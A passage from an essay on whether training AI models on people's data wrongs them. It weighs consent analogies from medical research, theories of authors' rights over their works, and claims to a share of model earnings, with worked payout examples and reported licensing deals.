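Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, start from medical consent and argue that it is hard to apply to AI training. A patient agrees to a particular procedure with known risks and a beginning and an end, but someone whose data goes into a generative model can't know what the model will produce. They give the example of a voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks. A model trained on the actor's voice might then imitate the actor endorsing a politician or giving financial advice.

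Biobanks have a similar problem, since nobody knows what future studies will use the samples for. The Common Rule allows broad consent for such cases, which must describe the types of research well enough for a reasonable person to expect the studies that are later done. A developer could describe a model's uses similarly. The voice actor's worry, like Kirkpatrick's about deepfakes, is also about outputs that imitate a particular person, so it hardly arises for most harmless uses.

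The second problem they raise is withdrawal. Research participants can leave a study at any time, and ASU could send back the blood. But removing one document's influence from a trained model is very difficult without training it again, so Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that people can't meaningfully withdraw consent. Research has a milder form of this problem. The joint statement on the Havasupai settlement doesn't mention the papers, and Dissent asked at the time whether the researchers could go on citing them. If withdrawal can't undo a use, there is more reason to take care in asking beforehand.

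The comparison is weakest for public web pages. Scientists and doctors usually deal with people who have come to them, but a crawler copies the words of strangers, who have placed no trust in the developer. A review board would probably also accept that asking everyone who wrote three billion pages would be impracticable. The board might never see the study, because research on publicly available information is exempt. So even if AI developers should follow the standards of medical research, those standards don't show that the man with the tap should have been asked.

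The case for asking is much stronger for a chatbot's users. They gave the company their messages for a purpose, as the Havasupai gave their blood. The company can reach them and could ask on a screen, so it can't claim that asking is impracticable. If a user has already said no, the closest research rule forbids waiving consent as long as her messages can identify her. She loses that protection if the company removes everything that identifies her, even though she refused.

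Research also has independent review, which AI training usually lacks. A US review board needs at least five members, including one from outside the institution, and members with a conflict of interest can't vote on the study. The Common Rule doesn't cover most companies that train models with their own money. Building a product may also not count as research under the rule, which defines research as work meant to contribute to general knowledge. So a company that wants to train on its users' messages usually decides for itself whether the risk to those users is minimal.

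## Claims of authors and artists over their works

A developer buys a second-hand copy of a novel that has been out of print for decades, scans it and trains a model on the text. The model retains nothing recognisable, and the novelist never finds out. The book reveals nothing private and she has never dealt with the developer, so she has little ground for complaint under privacy or research ethics. If the developer has wronged her, it is because she has a claim over the novel as its author.

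Theories of intellectual property try to explain why anyone should control things like novels, songs and inventions, which many people can use at once. Lawyers and philosophers mostly use them to justify copyright and patents. These theories help the novelist only if they give authors a claim that doesn't depend on harm and is wide enough to cover training.

### Incentives to write

In Britain and the US, the usual justification for copyright is that it encourages people to write. A novel takes years to write and minutes to copy, so without protection copiers could undercut authors, and fewer people would write. But protection also makes books more expensive and harder to build on. *Market Design for AI* (2026) describes the dispute over training in terms of this trade-off. Some scholars fear that unrestricted training will discourage good work, and others reply that innovation depends on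 access to data.

If copyright exists only to encourage authors to write, the novelist has no complaint. She finished her book long before anyone could have paid to train on it, so the prospect of payment can't have encouraged her. The legal scholar Shyamkrishna Balganesh wants to build this reasoning into the law by making copyright owners prove that the copier's use was foreseeable. Gordon (2009) explains in *Trespass-Copyright Parallels and the Harm-Benefit Distinction* that, on this view, control over a market the author couldn't foresee is only a windfall.

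A novelist who starts a book today can foresee that AI may be trained on it, and a rule requiring developers to ask her permission might encourage her to write. But the rule's purpose would be to give the public more novels. If a developer broke the rule without doing any harm, that purpose wouldn't explain why she in particular deserved an apology. Justifying the ban on harmless trespass by its results has the same problem.

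The theory also gives readers less security than they might expect. Drassinower (2011), in *A Note on Incentives, Rights, and the Public Domain in Copyright Law*, points out that one common argument for letting people use works freely is that arranging a licence for every small use costs too much. Once software can charge a fraction of a cent per use, neither the developer nor someone who wants to quote a line of the novel in a letter can rely on that argument.

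### Labour and Locke's proviso

John Locke argued in 1690 that people own themselves and their labour, so they can come to own unowned things by working on them, as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others. Adam Moore, who also defends the control account of privacy, applies this argument to ideas in *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited* (2012). He holds that creating a work gives its author a weak claim to control it, much as a student's work can give her a claim to a good grade. The claim becomes a right if the author's control leaves nobody worse off than they were immediately before she created the work. Normally nobody is worse off, because the work didn't exist for anyone to have access to.

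Moore calls this proviso a version of "no harm, no foul", but it is a condition on claiming a work. It doesn't allow people, including AI developers, to use someone else's work whenever that does no harm. In one of Moore's examples, Fred writes down his new recipe for spicy Chinese noodles and Ginger snatches the note. Fred has a perfect memory, so he can cook the noodles as well as before. Moore thinks Ginger wrongs Fred anyway, because Fred has lost control of what he created.

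It is fair to ask why harmlessness should support Fred's claim to the recipe but not Ginger's copying of it. Moore answers that Fred has invested part of his life in the recipe, whereas Ginger has simply taken it. He also borrows the case of Dr. Demento, who drugs people and uses their bodies for eight hours a night, leaving them as rested as if they had slept. Demento clearly wrongs them, but their bodies already belonged to them. Like the nap, the case shows that harmless use of what belongs to you can wrong you, but not that a recipe still belongs to you once other people know it.

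Himma's *Abundance, Rights, and Interests* (2005) makes a similar appeal to the author's life. Critics of intellectual property say that ideas need no owners because everyone can use them at once, and Himma replies that writing them down uses up somebody's limited time. This is a good reply to the claim that authors' interests don't matter at all. But a novelist has spent years on her book whether or not a developer trains on it, so it takes a further argument to show that her sacrifice gives her a claim against a use that doesn't harm her.

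If Moore is right, the novelist has a claim even if she is not harmed, and it is very wide. Ginger took a collection of ideas from Fred, and she would have taken the same thing by memorising the note. A novelist with the same right could object to a younger writer who studied her plots without asking. Moore can narrow the claim by appealing to agreement. He suggests that society gains access to works by offering authors limited rights, in which case the novelist's claim is only as wide as the terms on which she published. Those terms let readers learn from her book but not reprint it, and nobody had thought about training. Moore told Schwartz (2026), in *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI*, that a model which picks up the "look and feel" of someone's writing technically breaks no copyright law, though he wants stronger protection.

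The proviso may also limit the claims of very successful authors. In an example of Gordon's that Moore discusses, an inventor's enzyme goes into the drinking water, and some people can no longer digest carbohydrates without it. If the inventor stops others from making it, those people are worse off than if she had never invented it. Moore replies that this wrongs them only if they never agreed to take the risk. Gordon thinks books and songs can similarly become part of people's lives, which is a reason to leave the public free to use them. If so, the proviso restricts a widely read novelist such as J.K. Rowling more than one with few readers.

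### The author's personality

Hegel thought people need property to give their will a form in the world. Some of his successors add that authors put so much of themselves into their works that their claim over their own character extends to those works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* entry lists several objections. It isn't clear that we own our character traits, and putting them into a work might be a way of abandoning them, as we abandon the hair and skin cells we shed. Some works also show nothing of their maker's personality, such as a new design for a safety pin or most advice about leaking taps.

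The theory fits the encyclopedia's example of a painting better. Friday buys a lost work by Crusoe at a garage sale, draws horns and moustaches on the figures and hangs it in a window on a busy street. Crusoe may have a complaint even if he loses no money, since passers-by may think less of him. Continental European law protects authors against this through moral rights, such as the right to claim authorship of a work and to prevent others from mutilating it.

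Training does nothing like this to the novel, because every copy still has the same words and the same name on the cover. Personality theory is more relevant when a model produces pictures that people mistake for Tomer Hanuka's, but then the complaint is about the model's output, and Hanuka would have the same complaint against a human forger.

Catanzaro, writing in a New York University law journal, argues that copyright should concentrate on moral rights, because machine-made work costs almost nothing and profit will no longer be a useful incentive for human artists. Bambauer and Woods (2026), in *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, think that moral-rights bills in the US Congress will almost certainly fail, because American law is so hostile to such rights. They advise artists to talk about money instead, which would make the artists' case depend on harm again.

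### Speaking in the author's name

Kant gave a different account in his 1785 essay on the unauthorised publication of books. He thought of a book as a speech that the author makes to the public through a publisher. Someone who prints it without permission makes the author speak through a person she never chose. This wrongs her even if she loses no sales, so Kant's account is an alternative to premise (1). On Kirkpatrick's view, the maker of a deepfake also exercises an authority that belongs to somebody else.

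Drassinower builds a theory of copyright on a similar idea, that a work is an act of communication. On this view, people infringe copyright only when they use a work as a work, that is, to communicate what the author communicated. His main illustration is *Baker v. Selden*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1879. Selden had written a book explaining a system of accounting, with blank forms for using it. The court held that Baker could use such forms to keep accounts, but added that nobody could reprint them in another book explaining the system. The marks on the paper would be the same in both cases, but only someone reprinting the forms in such a book would be repeating what Selden had said.

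Borghi's *Copyright use and the many faces of property* describes how Drassinower applies his account of copyright to computers. One company repeatedly copied students' essays to detect plagiarism, and Google scanned whole books to make them searchable. American courts excused both as fair use. Drassinower thinks they should have said that there was no use to excuse, because nobody was passing on the content of the essays or books. Borghi calls texts copied in this way "raw material for algorithms".

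Training looks like another example. The program uses the novel's words only to test and correct the model's guesses, without anyone reading the novel or hearing from the novelist.

On Drassinower's theory, training in itself is not a use of the novel as a work, because the test concerns what people do with the expression, and words can be useful to somebody without being repeated to an audience. One objection is that Baker's forms had a purpose other than explanation, whereas a language model learns from the very thing that copyright protects, the author's choice and order of words. The model also produces more writing, unlike a plagiarism detector. But a plagiarism detector needs the exact words too, as does a linguist who counts how novelists use commas. That the model later writes other things seems to me irrelevant, unless those things contain the novelist's words.

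Other things the developer does may be open to Kant's complaint. If a chatbot prints long passages of a novel, somebody is delivering the novelist's speech to a reader, whether or not that reader would ever have bought the book. A developer that publishes its corpus also makes the text itself public, which is closer to an unauthorised edition than a file of weights is. Awkwardly, this would make Ettinger and colleagues, who released their corpus for transparency, more exposed to the complaint than a company that kept its corpus secret.

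Borghi worries that, under Drassinower's theory, someone can use other people's work freely and then become the exclusive owner of what they make from it. He sees no great problem with the free use itself. He compares the situation to a California case in which doctors developed a patented cell line from a leukaemia patient's tissue. The court held in 1990 that the patient didn't own the cell line, because he had contributed no inventive effort, though he could sue his doctors for breaching their duty to him. Borghi's worry applies to a developer that trains freely on everyone's books and lets nobody else have the weights, but not to one that gives the weights away. The objection is to what the developer keeps for itself, so it would hold even if the training wronged nobody.

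### Copying and trespass

The law seems to favour the novelist more than the theories do. Gordon points out that copyright infringement has much the same structure in US law as trespass to land. Neither a landowner nor a copyright owner has to prove that the defendant did any damage or acted unreasonably, although copyright law has more exceptions. If the law is right to treat the two alike, harmless copying wrongs an author just as an uninvited nap wrongs the owner of the bed.

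Gordon thinks the law should not treat them alike. We let landowners decide how to use their land partly because we expect self-interest to guide them well. If somebody else could make better use of a field, they can usually offer to buy it. Gordon expects this to work less well for texts, because people try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. In experiments, people put a higher price on a coffee mug they have been given than on an identical one they would have to buy. Gordon adds that this caution is often sensible. If your flat burns down, you also have to find somewhere to live and miss work, and winning the price of a flat in a lottery wouldn't change your life as much. A harmless use threatens no loss of this kind, so the owner has little reason to consider it and may never license uses that would benefit everyone. Gordon presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

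Asking for permission can also interrupt creative work. Gordon imagines lawyers telling Bob Dylan to stop in the middle of a song until he has permission for the phrases he is quoting. Partly for this reason, she has explored a rule that would make copiers liable only if the owner could prove harm, or could prove that the copiers were arranging licences and other paperwork anyway while making their work. The second condition is important for AI. Meta's staff, for example, were negotiating with publishers before they turned to LibGen, so another request would not have interrupted creative work. This part of Gordon's argument gives a songwriter a much stronger defence than a large company, although even a large company couldn't negotiate with everyone who wrote three billion web pages.

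Gordon asks which rule would work best. Her answer doesn't settle whether the novelist has been wronged, but it does weaken the analogy with the nap. The strict rule about bedrooms protects people's privacy and keeps the bed free for its owner. But as Justice Holmes observed in 1908, someone can copy a work a thousand miles from its owner without the owner ever knowing, and the owner can go on using it.

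### The comparison with human learning

Artists have always learned from other artists without asking. Shoemaker (2024), in *Is AI Art Theft?*, uses this fact against the idea that image generators wrong the artists whose pictures went into training. He imagines a popular digital artist, David Davidson, whose fans have begun using Midjourney to make pictures in his style. Shoemaker accepts that Davidson may lose income, and thinks society should do something about it, such as fund the arts more generously. What he denies is that the developers have done anything like stealing from him. (Goetze argues in *AI Art is Theft* (2024) that they have stolen artists' labour, which raises the separate question of who should share in the earnings.)

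Shoemaker compares training AI to visiting the Louvre and filling a notebook with general descriptions of the sculptures, including their heights, materials, curves and shadows, and how these go together. You then sell the notebook to a sculptor. The notebook copies no sculpture, and you have wronged no sculptor by writing it. To object, a sculptor would need a right against any use of her work, not only against copying.

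Patents give inventors something like that right, but they are hard to get. An invention must be new, useful and not obvious, and only 55.8% of US applications filed between 1996 and 2005 succeeded. Copyright arises automatically whenever someone writes or draws something original. If every drawing came with a right as strong as a patent, artists would need licences from everyone who had influenced them, and Shoemaker expects that struggling artists would pay more than they received.

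He then considers Kant's side of the question and reaches the same result. Training shows Davidson's pictures to nobody, so it doesn't make him speak. Davidson might say that he owns his style, but then a human admirer who paints in it wrongs him as well. The argument has a simple form:

(1) People who learn from a published work without permission don't wrong its author.

(2) There is no morally relevant difference between their learning and training a model on the work.

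(3) So training a model on the work without permission doesn't wrong its author.

*Understanding Intellectual Property* (2024) helps explain premise (1). If two people independently write the same poem, each has a copyright in their own poem, but the second person to invent a machine can infringe the first one's patent. According to the article, this is because an artistic work's identity depends partly on who made it, whereas an invention is defined by its structure. If so, an author has a claim over what she made but not over the patterns other people can find in it, and most of what a model learns is patterns.

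Shoemaker's argument is limited in two ways. He assumes that the finished generator contains no copies, which is false of models that have memorised pictures or books. His visitor to the Louvre also entered legitimately. A student who shoplifts a book about sculpture wrongs the shop, even if she does nothing wrong by learning from it. Similarly, the argument doesn't excuse a developer that gets its books from a pirate library, because the complaint is about how it obtained the copies.

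Opponents have to attack premise (2), and many do so by pointing to scale. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new legal right over AI training, to protect copyright holders from systems that can process vast amounts of material. Shoemaker would call this ad hoc, since its only purpose would be to shelter artists from the kind of disruption that weavers had to endure when power looms arrived. His objection isn't decisive against a law, because legislatures often protect particular trades. But a right that exists to prevent lost income gives our novelist no moral claim, as she has lost none. It is also hard to see how scale could give her one, since training the model on millions of other books is not something the developer did to her.

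### Freedom of thought, and the gallery's rule against cameras

Developers often put Shoemaker's point in terms of freedom. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2026) says that anyone who can legally access information should be free to read it, analyse it and build on it. In *The Right to Restrict AI Training*, McIntyre (2026) gives two arguments for treating models differently from people. Bozenhard (2026) describes and criticises both arguments in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*.

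McIntyre's first argument supposes that authors do have a right like a patent over their works. When a person learns from a novel, that right conflicts with their freedom of thought, which typically outweighs it. A model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so nothing outweighs the author's right against the developer. This would explain why people may learn from a novel that developers may not train on.

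The word "outweighs" causes a problem, because a claim that is outweighed is still a claim and can leave a debt, as it did with John's pie. Every art student would then owe something to every painter she had learned from. McIntyre could say instead that the author's right never extended to human thought, but then we need a reason to believe that it extends beyond copying at all. People also think with the help of models, so restricting training limits what they can learn by asking them. McIntyre ends up doubting that authors have such a broad right, because of the nature of authorship.

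He is more confident in his second argument, which compares websites to art galleries. A gallery can let visitors look at its paintings but forbid cameras. Similarly, a website's owner can let people read it but forbid crawlers that collect text for training. A visitor who secretly photographs a painting wrongs the gallery, even if they use no flash and nobody ever sees the picture. So an owner can have a claim without being harmed, and this doesn't count against human learning, because people who read the site in the ordinary way keep to its terms. The argument fits Ripstein's account of the napper, because the developer uses something that plainly belongs to somebody else to get the text.

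But it belongs to the site owner, who is often not the author. McIntyre says that authors can negotiate with owners for protection. Bozenhard replies that this ignores who has power in the art world. A few famous artists can bargain with a prestigious gallery, but the rest need the gallery far more than it needs them. Artists are in the same position with the big platforms, which can also change their rules or train models on what their users post. Bozenhard's example is Meta, which has trained its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, in many countries without giving users a practical way to opt out. An illustrator who leaves Instagram to avoid this may lose her audience.

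This objection limits whom the right protects but does not refute the right itself. The woman who blogs about her illness on her own website can bar crawlers, and a developer that ignores the bar wrongs her. Two other limits seem to me more serious. The claim covers how a developer gets a copy from a particular source, but not copies it gets elsewhere. Our novelist has no website, and the developer bought her book in a shop. An author whose book is in a shadow library also can't rely on its operators to enforce a rule on her behalf, as an artist might rely on a gallery.

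The right could also give owners too much control. Noble, writing on the technology site Techdirt, warns about proposed standards that would let websites identify automated visitors and turn away any they disliked, including competitors, dissidents and people who haven't paid. A gallery would be within its property rights to admit only flattering critics, but we might not want the whole web to work like that.

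### Responsibility for one's inspirations

Bozenhard proposes another difference between people and models. Artists are responsible for what they do with other people's work, and he calls this "inspirational responsibility". It is partly moral, since we blame plagiarists and expect artists to acknowledge and respect those they draw on. It is also partly aesthetic, since we praise James Joyce for what he made of the *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, and may blame writers of fan fiction who add nothing to the original. We can even ask people why they are reading a book of misogynistic jokes. A model can't deserve praise or blame, or give its reasons, because it isn't a person. (Some philosophers disagree, and argue that AI systems can be blameworthy.) Bozenhard thinks this kind of responsibility could justify restricting training while leaving human learning alone, because creative life depends on it.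 He doesn't yet say what right authors would have.

The difference is real, but a learner's lack of responsibility can't be enough on its own to make learning from a work a wrong to its author. A search engine can't be held responsible for what it does with a novelist's words, yet indexing her website doesn't wrong her. Toddlers learn to draw from picture books long before anyone could hold them responsible for their influences, and they don't wrong the illustrators.

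There are also people who can take responsibility. Somebody at the company chose the corpus, and somebody prompted the model for a picture in Hanuka's style and then put it on sale. On the first point, Bozenhard answers that responsibility may be spread across so many people that there is too much of it. That is a practical nuisance, but it doesn't mean nobody is responsible, and film crews manage to share responsibility among hundreds of people.

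Suppose we accept the proposal anyway. It protects the practice of attribution and trust among artists, and a single unnoticed use does not damage that practice. Bozenhard could say that rules protecting a practice apply even when breaking them does no harm, as Hume thought the rules of property do. The most natural such rule would require people to acknowledge what they have drawn on. A developer could largely comply by publishing a list of the books it trained on. The novelist would then have a complaint if the list left her out, but she still couldn't forbid the training.

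### How wide each claim is

| Ground of the claim | Does it give a claim without harm? | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | No, though it may justify a general rule | Whatever would encourage enough new work to be worth the cost |
| Labour (Moore) | Yes | All unauthorised use, including human learning, unless the terms of publication allow it |
| Personality | Yes, in some cases | Altering a work, or misrepresenting its author |
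| Speech (Kant, Drassinower) | Yes | Delivering the work to an audience, so long passages in a model's output and perhaps a published corpus, but not training itself |
| Gordon's suggested rule | Only against copiers who are already arranging licences | Otherwise, only harmful copying |
| A patent-like right (McIntyre's first argument) | Yes, if authors have such a right, which McIntyre doubts | All training, but not human learning |
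| The site owner's right (McIntyre's second argument) | Yes, but it belongs to the site owner | Crawling against the site's rules, but not copies from elsewhere |
| Responsibility (Bozenhard) | Not as it stands | Perhaps a right to acknowledgement |

The developer that trained on the out-of-print novel bought its copy, published none of the text and built a model that can't reproduce it. Only the labour theory and the patent-like right clearly cover what it did. The labour theory would also apply to a young writer who studied the same novel, and McIntyre doesn't accept the patent-like right. The novelist therefore probably has no claim against the training. Sending a letter to forbid it would not give her one, because refusing permission only makes a difference if the other person needed it. If the developer had taken the book from a shadow library, she could object to the pirated copy, whether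 or not anyone trained a model on it.

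## Claims to a share of what the data earn

The novelist whose out-of-print book went into a corpus probably can't complain that the developer trained on it without asking. She may still complain that the developer makes money from a model she helped to build and has given her nothing. Many creators say this without wanting training to end. *Dream machine* (2026) notes that their argument for credit and payment "doesn't require AI training to stop".

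As with the lost licence fee, she first needs a reason to think she was owed the money. People have looked for one in the ideas of free-riding, unjust enrichment and exploitation.

### Free-riding

Free-riding means benefiting from other people's work without doing your share. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people accept limits on their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them the same in return. If your neighbours take turns clearing snow from a shared road, and you use the road but never help, they can complain even though your driving does not make them worse off.

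*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) similarly describes AI companies as defectors from the information commons, and calls the money that returns to the people who built the commons "a pittance". It also considers the reply that AI gives something back, as a fertiliser company does by selling farmers a product that makes their land more productive. That reply is stronger for a developer that gives away its weights than for one that charges for access, because selling people something useful is not the same as contributing to what they share.

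The charge fits Wikipedia better than most of the web, because its editors maintain a shared resource under common rules. But they publish under a licence that lets anyone reuse the articles commercially if they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. The man who explained how to fix a tap wasn't part of a joint enterprise. Many readers may have saved a plumber's fee by following his advice, and a plumber may have earned money from it, but none of them owes him anything.

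The legal scholar Mark Lemley defends free-riding in *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding*. He argues that in American law free competition is the norm and intellectual property is an exception to it. Making a factory pay for polluting a river gives it a reason to pollute less, but charging people for enjoying the sight of a garden does no comparable good unless the gardener would otherwise stop gardening. So a developer's gain from someone's work doesn't show that the developer owes them anything.

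### Unjust enrichment

The law sometimes makes people give up a gain even if nobody lost by it. In a Kentucky case from 1936, a hotel owner showed tourists round a cave that ran partly under his neighbour's land. The neighbour couldn't have used the cave himself, because the only entrance was on the hotel owner's land, but the court still awarded him a share of the profits.

The novelist wants this kind of payment, but the hotel owner's gain was unjust because it came from a trespass on ground the neighbour owned. Unless the novelist has a similar claim over the use of her book, the developer's gain is no more unjust than the plumber's. In *On Owning Information*, Gordon (1992) calls the urge to make people pay for such benefits the "restitutionary impulse". Under one of the models she examines, whatever has value is property, which would let the gardener bill people who walk past.

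Unjust enrichment is more useful for calculating what a developer owes once we know that it did wrong. *Position* (2026), which deals with unlawfully obtained training data, argues that the developer owes the money it saved by avoiding the market, rather than the retail price of the works. It adds that deleting the files doesn't remove the developer's head start. On this view, a developer that used a shadow library may owe an author more than the price of one copy.

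### Exploitation

To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them, which can happen through a deal that they accept and that benefits both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. As the philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out, she is better off than if nobody had sold her any. She is worse off only in comparison with a fair deal.

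Reddit's users may be in this position. They use the forum for free, and many are probably better off for it. Before going public in 2024, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total (Quartz, 2026). *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) points out that the volunteers who wrote the posts received nothing. The users accepted the terms and enjoyed the site, but that doesn't settle whether they were wronged, because the hiker also agreed to her deal and benefited from it.

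A fair deal is hard to define. Splitting the gains equally doesn't work, because if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she already gets 99.9% of them, and an equal split would make her pay more. Wertheimer proposes the price that a competitive market would set if neither side could exploit the other's ignorance or desperation. That would be a dollar or two for the water. For a single forum post it might be almost nothing, because millions of other posts would work just as well.

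The novelist's case is also puzzling because she made no deal. The developer could have left her book out and paid her nothing, and nobody would say that this wronged her. If it uses the book and pays her nothing, she is just as well off, so it is unclear how using the book could be worse than leaving it out. We could answer that using the book creates a gain, and that fairness governs how people divide gains. But this answer relies on the common view that exploitation is wrong because it is unfair, and Ferguson argues that this view fails. It also leaves open how much of the gain she is owed.

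### Goetze on stolen labour

Goetze's *AI Art is Theft* starts from an artist's comparison with baking. Bakers buy their wheat from farmers, but AI developers have, in effect, built robots that harvest the farmers' wheat without asking and deliver it to bakers. Goetze accepts that nobody has removed a painting from its owner's wall, and that image generators only occasionally copy a picture. What the developers steal is labour:

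1. By Locke's argument, an artist owns the picture she makes, because she has worked on things that anybody may use, such as ideas, techniques and works out of copyright.
2. Someone who takes what she owns and makes a product from it without permission steals her labour, even if they add work of their own.
3. Developers of image generators did this with billions of pictures.
4. So they stole artists' labour.

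One objection is that a farmer whose wheat is taken no longer has it, while an artist whose picture is used for training still has the picture. Goetze replies that labour theft "need not deprive the victim of anything" and is wrong because it disrespects the victim by using what belongs to them without their consent.

Another objection is that if training AI on artists' work is theft, human artists who learn from that work are thieves too. Goetze answers that artists share their work knowing that it will inspire other people, but no established norm lets companies collect it for training. Goetze also argues that the results differ, because image generators threaten the livelihoods of poorly paid artists and enrich large companies. This conflicts with John Rawls's principle that social inequalities are fair only if they benefit the worst off. Repeatedly ignoring artists' wishes also undermines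 their self-respect, on Goetze's account.

The four steps don't depend on lost income. If an image generator flopped and no artist lost a commission, its developers would still have stolen labour. But without lost income, the defence of human artists has to rely mostly on the lack of a norm that allows AI training. Goetze assumes that a new use of published work needs explicit consent until a norm allows it. By that standard, the first search engines also stole from everyone whose pages they copied. Lost income doesn't strengthen the defence much, because artists whose pictures no developer used lose income too.

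The argument doesn't support a claim to a share either. Goetze says royalties wouldn't cure the injustice, since image generators would still outproduce human artists. And if the wrong is the lack of consent, the artist's complaint is that the developer used her work without asking, a complaint we already set aside.

### Dividing a billion dollars

Suppose we accept anyway that everyone whose work went into a model should share in its earnings. A developer sets aside $1 billion to pay the contributors to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 3's. The corpus contains 200,000 novels of 130,000 tokens each and 10 billion web pages.

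If the developer pays the same for every work, the novelist and the man with the tap each get ten cents. If it pays by length, she gets $8.67. Her share also depends on how much else is in the corpus. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-3, an earlier model, was trained on about 240 billion unique tokens, and dividing the same money by length across a corpus of that size would give her $542.

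To measure contributions instead, Jia and colleagues suggest using Shapley values, which come from game theory. A group's Shapley value is the amount it adds, averaged over every order in which the groups could join. Suppose that the developer tests models trained on different parts of the corpus. The model scores 0 points with no data, 4 with only the novels, 94 with only the web pages and 100 with both. The novels add 4 points if they come first and 6 if they come last:

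novels' share = ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (100 − 94) = 5 points

So the novelists get 5% of the money, or $50 million, and the web authors get the rest.

| How the developer divides $1 billion | Each novel | Each web page |
|---|---|---|
| Equally per work | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| By length | $8.67 | about 10 cents |
| By measured contribution, then equally within each group | $250 | 9.5 cents |

The developer might prefer to pay each author only the earnings it would lose without that author's work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, report that performance typically grows as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5. With an exponent of 0.4, losing 1% of the data lowers performance by about 0.4%. If earnings are proportional to performance, each author gets only 40% of an equal share, and the developer keeps $600 million. That would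 be a poor way to divide earnings that depend on all the works together.

Even so, one contributor's fair share can be close to zero, as it is for the man with the tap. The novelists as a group, though, would be due $50 million under these made-up scores. Nobody could run such tests for each of billions of authors, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call attribution computationally intractable for models trained on millions of sources. Sending someone 9.5 cents would also cost more than 9.5 cents, so a common fund would make more sense for the web pages.

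A collective licence for publishers, which Yahoo was the first to take out, avoids the problem by counting something easier. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that the licence allocates money by how much an AI product uses a publisher's content in its answers and whether the product credits the publisher. This leaves out whatever the content contributed to the model's weights.

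### What licences sell for

At the end of November 2026, Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported a multi-year agreement whose price is not public. In the clearest book deal, HarperCollins licensed some of its older non-fiction titles for three years. Authors had to opt in and received half of the fee, according to Publishers Weekly (2024). These are some of the deals with reported prices, the latest first:

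| Date | Seller and buyer | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | News Corp, Meta | up to $50 million a year for three years | Davies |
| 2025 | New York Times, Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Quartz |
| November 2024 | HarperCollins, reportedly Microsoft | $5,000 a book | Publishers Weekly |
| May 2024 | News Corp, OpenAI | more than $250 million over five years | Quartz |
| 2024 | Freepik, unnamed AI companies | 2–4 cents an image | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |

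At $5,000 each, the 200,000 novels in the example would cost $1 billion, the whole sum the developer had set aside. Prices like this show that some developers will pay for books, despite what Meta's lawyers argued.

But the prices are not a good measure of what developers owe. Many of the news deals aren't only for training. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, notes that they commonly let chatbots consult the articles when answering users, and The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is fading from such deals. Buyers may also be paying to avoid lawsuits. If courts decide that training requires no licence, prices will probably fall, so the prices can't settle whether developers needed one. (The $3,000 a book in the Bartz settlement was for pirated copies, not for training.)

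The prices could also be unfairly low. In the model in *Market Design for AI*, a dominant AI company pushes down what it pays creators. Wertheimer's hypothetical market excludes that kind of pressure. The known prices may be unusual too. Of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues found, 57 had no public price, and one publisher told AdNews that the well-known deals are outliers (*AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry*, 2026).

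Finally, the seller is often not the person who did the work. Only 7 of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined paid the original creators. *Le Monde*, an exception, gives its journalists 25% of the revenue from its AI deals. People who contribute personal data through Vana, a company that pools it, typically receive a few dollars, according to Quartz.

### Payment without permission

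A developer can satisfy a claim to a share without asking anyone. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* mentions proposals for levies and for compulsory licences, which let people use a work for a set fee whether or not its owner agrees. A government could also tax AI companies and distribute the money. Under any of these schemes, an author who objected to training would be paid but couldn't stop it. The article's own proposal, an exclusive right to license training called a "learnright", would let owners refuse at any price, and a complaint that is only about money doesn't justify that veto.

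Payment may not protect artists' livelihoods either. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work alongside AI content trained on it. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it has to keep prices low enough for the weaker creator to make sales, or she will leave and take her data with her. If it must share its AI revenue, she stays for the payments, so the platform can raise the price of creators' work until nobody buys hers. Both creators still end up with more money. The model assumes that creators can withdraw their data by leaving, but people whose pages a crawler has copied usually can't.

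Unlike a claim to a share of the earnings, a claim to control is not settled by payment. If the napper left you $200, you could still complain that he had slept in your bed. Similarly, a user who told a company not to train on her messages still has a complaint if it trains on them and pays her.

Consent doesn't settle whether people are owed a share, either. Reddit's users could have agreed to every use of their posts and still received an unfair deal.

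## Has consent been given, refused or never asked for?

Reddit's users accepted its terms, but it isn't obvious that they agreed to AI training. Someone who joined in 2010 to talk about bicycles would have ticked a box, and fourteen years later the company was selling access to her posts. Whether she consented to that depends on what she knew, how free she was to refuse and what the terms covered.

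Whether someone consented, refused or was never asked matters only if she has a claim to waive. A runner doesn't consent to being overtaken, but the faster runner doesn't wrong her. The man who explained how to fix a tap probably has no claim against training, so whether he consented makes little difference. Consent matters a great deal for private messages, patients' notes and pictures of people's faces.

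### What makes consent valid

The philosopher Tom Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, counts consent as valid when it releases someone from a duty. On a common view in medical ethics, valid consent requires that the person be able to make the decision, make it freely, receive the relevant information, understand it, and actually give consent.

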